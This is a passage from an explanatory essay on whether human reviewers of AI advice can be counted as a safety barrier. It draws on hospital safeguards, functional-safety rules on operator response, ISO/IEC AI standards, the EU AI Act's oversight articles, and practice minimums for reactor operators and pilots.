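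Hospitals are adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement (Diaz, 2026, *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*). At the Brooklyn Hospital Center in New York, staff must be able to do a task without AI before they may use an AI tool for it (DistilINFO, *Hospitals Fight AI Over-Reliance With Foundational Skills Rule*). Banner Health scrutinises every AI tool before trainees can use it (Dyrda, 2026, *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*).

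The Brooklyn rule addresses newcomers who never acquire a skill. On its own, it doesn't stop the skill from fading, so a nurse who qualifies this January may be badly out of practice by the following January. It also doesn't show whether she would object to a wrong recommendation. No published trial appears to have tested whether this rule or any of the other hospital safeguards makes staff better at catching an advisor's errors.

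Hospitals could also schedule regular days without AI, the nearest equivalent to Bainbridge's hands-on period in each shift. The Polish colonoscopy centres in effect did this, and their doctors' unaided detection rate fell anyway. If AI caused the fall, a great deal of unaided work did not prevent it. The Japanese doctors also alternated between working with and without AI, and they did not get worse. Neither study compared these doctors with others who used AI every day, so neither can show whether the days without it helped.

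The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society is the largest professional body in Bainbridge's field. Its *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use* recommends realistic tests with representative users before a safety-critical system goes into use. The tests should demonstrate that people can detect the AI's poor performance and safely take over in the time available, even when inattentive or busy with other tasks. It also recommends new training after every software update. A hospital could run such a test by giving staff a simulated shift with several patients and one piece of wrong advice. This would show whether a nurse who has established under Brooklyn's rule that she can do the task alone still does it when the machine's advice conflicts with her judgment.

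## Standards and laws that count on a person to intervene

Some industries put a number on how much they rely on a person. Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with protective systems, such as a valve that shuts off fuel when a tank is full. For barriers that rarely have to act, engineers use the *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that the barrier doesn't work when it is needed. A barrier with a probability of 0.1 fails one time in ten, so it cuts the risk by a factor of ten. Engineers call this reduction the credit they take for the barrier.

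Sometimes the barrier includes an operator who has to act. An old guidance document on control systems from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) gives 0.1 as the typical probability that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may reduce this to 0.01, the lowest figure HSE allows. These figures are assumptions for engineers' calculations and don't describe any particular operator.

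HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, last updated in 2020, sets out how inspectors treat a site's claim that an operator's response to an alarm reduces risk. If the site claims a reduction by a factor of up to ten, it has to document, test and maintain that alarm more carefully than ordinary ones. If it claims more than ten, the alarm and the operator together count as a safety instrumented system and have to meet a stricter standard.

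### Nine errors in ten, or five

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the gauge on a fuel tank fails about once every ten years, and that the tank then overflows unless something stops it. The barriers are an operator who responds to a high-level alarm and an automatic cut-off that fails one time in 100. If the barriers are independent, engineers can estimate how often the tank will overflow by multiplying the frequency of gauge failures by each barrier's probability of failure.

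| Share of gauge failures the operator catches | Overflows with the operator alone | Overflows with the operator and the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 9 in 10, as claimed | One in 100 years | One in 10,000 years |
| 5 in 10 | One in 20 years | One in 2,000 years |
| None, because the alarm uses the faulty gauge | One in 10 years | One in 1,000 years |

If the operator actually catches only five failures in ten, the risk is five times what the site claimed, however many other barriers it has. To get back to one overflow in 10,000 years, the site would need a cut-off that fails only one time in 500.

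The same arithmetic applies to an advisory system. Suppose a hospital's system makes 100,000 recommendations a year and 100 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 90% of the errors lets 10 through, while one who catches half lets 50 through, though the hospital's paperwork could look the same in both cases.

### What an operator has to do to earn the credit

In December 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield depot, north of London, and the vapour exploded. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, the final report of Britain's Process Safety Leadership Group, explains when a site may count an operator's response as a barrier. There has to be an alarm, and somebody has to work out what to do and have the means to stop the flow in time. The alarm can't come from the gauge whose failure caused the problem, and the operator can't depend on a valve that has already failed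 to close. The site also has to keep checking that the response works, by giving people practical tests comparable to its functional tests of equipment.

The safety consultant Bridges (2017) adds in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations* that nobody should count on an operator to fix a problem that the operator's own mistake started. Whatever caused the mistake, such as tiredness or a faulty instruction, is probably still there.

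He normally wants operators to have more than five minutes to respond from the control room, or more than ten if they have to go out into the plant. He cites data on nuclear control rooms suggesting that people have a 90% chance of diagnosing a fault correctly in ten minutes and a 99% chance in 40. But under the method he describes, a site can take no credit for an operator who has to diagnose a novel fault, which is the situation that most worried Bainbridge. Engineers using the method assume that the operator will fail in that case.

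Some companies think that a written procedure and a training course justify a figure of 0.1. Bridges disagrees, and prefers drills in which operators show that they can respond correctly in time. A unit with 20 operators and 130 alarm responses would need 2,600 drills to test every operator on every response once. One American nuclear plant sets aside about 200 hours a year per operator for refresher training, including 60 for demonstrating responses to critical alarms. Many people in the chemical industry think this takes too long, so Bridges suggests testing random combinations of operators and alarms.

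His firm also has a formula for sites that estimate reliability without drills. It starts with an error rate of 0.0008 for a task people practise several times a day, then multiplies it to account for poor conditions and lack of practice. In his example, slight fatigue and the lack of a standard for spoken communication multiply the rate by six, and practising only twice a year multiplies it by 16.5. The resulting error rate is 0.079, just low enough for the operator to earn credit. Practising once a year gives a rate above 0.1, which earns no credit, although Bridges suggests elsewhere that one drill a year may be enough. The multipliers are a consultancy's rule of thumb, and I wouldn't treat them as precise to two digits.

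Even with explicit rules, sites have tended to overstate how reliable their operators are. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, describes optimistic claims about human reliability in the risk studies that companies submitted to HSE, and notes that it is hard to establish whether operators stay as reliable as first estimated. After Buncefield, depots still relied on operators to control filling and respond to alarms, but added an electromechanical barrier as a last resort.

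The report on fuel storage also covers alerts, similar to an advisor, that operators can set up to tell them when a tank is nearly full. A site can't count these alerts as a separate barrier, because they rely on the same operator who was already supposed to stop the flow. The report warns that operators may come to depend on them to know when to act, which would make claims about the operators' reliability unrealistic.

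Under these standards, a person who reviews AI recommendations would often earn no credit. No alarm sounds when the advice is wrong, there may be no written procedure for the right response, and the reviewer may be working from the same record as the AI. Reviewers usually have more time than control-room operators and may catch many errors, but an engineer needs evidence of how many they catch before taking credit for their review.

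### Machine learning under human supervision

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted, applies functional safety to AI. It notes that mature safety standards don't cover AI and that some forbid it. It gives each system a usage level based on what the AI does, including whether it can make decisions automatically. It also gives each system a technology class based on whether engineers have methods for showing that the AI is safe enough. Existing standards are sufficient for Class I, but Class II needs additional methods. For Class III, no adequate methods were known when the report came out. Deep-learning models are likely to be in Class II or III.

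Requiring a person to approve each decision may change a system's usage level, but not its class. A Class III model still has no accepted route into a safety function, or into a role that can indirectly affect one. Engineers can use such a model if they separate it so thoroughly that it can't affect the safety function.

The technical report does allow for a human supervisor who approves decisions or steps in at critical moments. It suggests supporting that person with a second system, such as a simulator that shows what different decisions would lead to. It warns that such supervision can fall short but gives no figure equivalent to HSE's 0.1, so an engineer who wanted to take credit for a reviewer would have to find the number elsewhere.

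A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. ISO/IEC registered Part 1, which will contain requirements, as a project in May 2024. Part 3, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period on 11 April 2026. According to BSI, the British standards body, the scope is the same as the original document's.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many used in recruitment, education and credit scoring. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.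 Authority matters in a case like Adam Hart's, where the nurse who spotted the problem couldn't change the order.

Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, and entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new date as 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as many medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

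Machinery now gets separate treatment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires the European Commission to write the AI Act's design requirements, including Article 14, into the rules for machines. The Commission does not have to carry over Article 26. Manufacturers would therefore have to make machines that people can oversee, but the duty to choose competent overseers would have to come from other law, such as workplace-safety rules.

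Gan and Gan point out that the Act doesn't specify how overseers stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how to verify that they could manage while part of the system is unavailable. Suppose a company appoints a well-qualified reviewer in 2028, and she spends the next five years approving recommendations that are nearly always right. A court might decide that she must still have the "necessary competence" in 2033, but the two articles set no testing interval or pass mark. The automation bias requirement is also modest, since warning people about a fallible aid did little in the Berlin experiments.

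This vagueness is defensible because the same two articles have to cover recruiters, teachers and bank staff, and no single number of practice hours would suit them all. Technical standards or each profession's regulators could supply the detail, as they have in nuclear power and aviation.

### Minimum practice for reactor operators and pilots

American rules for reactor operators, which Gan and Gan summarise, are much more specific. To keep an active licence, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each calendar quarter. Anyone who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision before returning to the job. Every licence holder also takes an operating test each year and practises specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary.

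The minimum comes to 56 or 60 hours a quarter, a little over a tenth of full-time work. In a highly automated plant, an operator could spend most of those hours watching, which keeps them familiar with the plant but gives them little practice handling a failure. The annual test and the simulator sessions make up for some of this.

Airline pilots in the United States must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days. The minimum is low. The long-haul captains in the Munich simulator study landed more than three times as often as it requires, yet about a quarter of them went outside the limits for a licence test. The rule also doesn't cover flying between takeoff and landing, when the autopilot is usually in use.

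In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) noted an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to include more hand flying in training and normal operations. It reasoned that continuous use of automation doesn't reinforce manual skills. A working group of government and industry made a similar recommendation later that year. But in 2016 the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA had no process for ensuring that pilots who used automation also stayed proficient at flying by hand, and that it wasn't in a good position to determine how often they flew manually.

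### What a rule for reviewers would have to measure

An equivalent rule for people who review AI advice would set a minimum number of cases per quarter. To be useful, it would count only cases in which the reviewer recorded an answer before seeing the advice or worked without the advisor, because approving recommendations may not count as practice. Even then, the rule would measure only recent practice, which is a rough predictor of skill.

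Gan and Gan argue that such rules should ensure that reviewers can detect errors unaided, at a stated level, until help arrives. The regulator or employer would first have to decide which errors matter, and then test reviewers on fresh cases with the advisor turned off. Repeating the test after several months of normal work would show how quickly their ability declines, and therefore how often they need testing.

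Reviewers could pass that test and still defer to the machine, so they would also need cases in which the advisor was switched on and gave wrong advice. These would have to be mixed with plenty of cases where the advice was good, because someone who rejected everything would catch every error. Ideally, reviewers wouldn't know which cases were tests. Airports already insert images of simulated threats into baggage screeners' normal work, but a hospital doing something similar would need a reliable way to stop the planted advice from reaching a patient.

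Waiting for 20 real errors would take too long, nearly four years at the rate of about five a year in the earlier hospital example. With 20 planted errors and a pass mark of 16, a reviewer who catches nine in ten errors on average would pass about 96% of the time, and one who catches five in ten would pass less than 1% of the time. But a reviewer who catches eight in ten would pass 63% of the time, despite letting through twice as many errors as a credit of 0.1 allows. Testing a whole department together would give a more precise average, but it could hide one reviewer who accepts almost everything.

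The rule would also have to cover everyone the decision depends on. Gan and Gan give the example of ICLR, a large AI conference, where submissions rose by 59.8% between 2024 and 2025. The number of reviewers more than doubled, but the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help decide which papers to accept, rose by only 31.9%. Each chair's load rose from 11.6 submissions to 14.1. A hospital could similarly have enough nurses to spot bad advice but too few doctors available to change the order.

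Finally, failing the test would need a consequence. A reactor operator who misses the minimum can't carry on as usual. If a reviewer failed, the hospital would have to stop counting that person as a barrier until they passed. Meanwhile, it would have to find another check on the advisor or stop using the advisor for decisions where an error could seriously harm someone.
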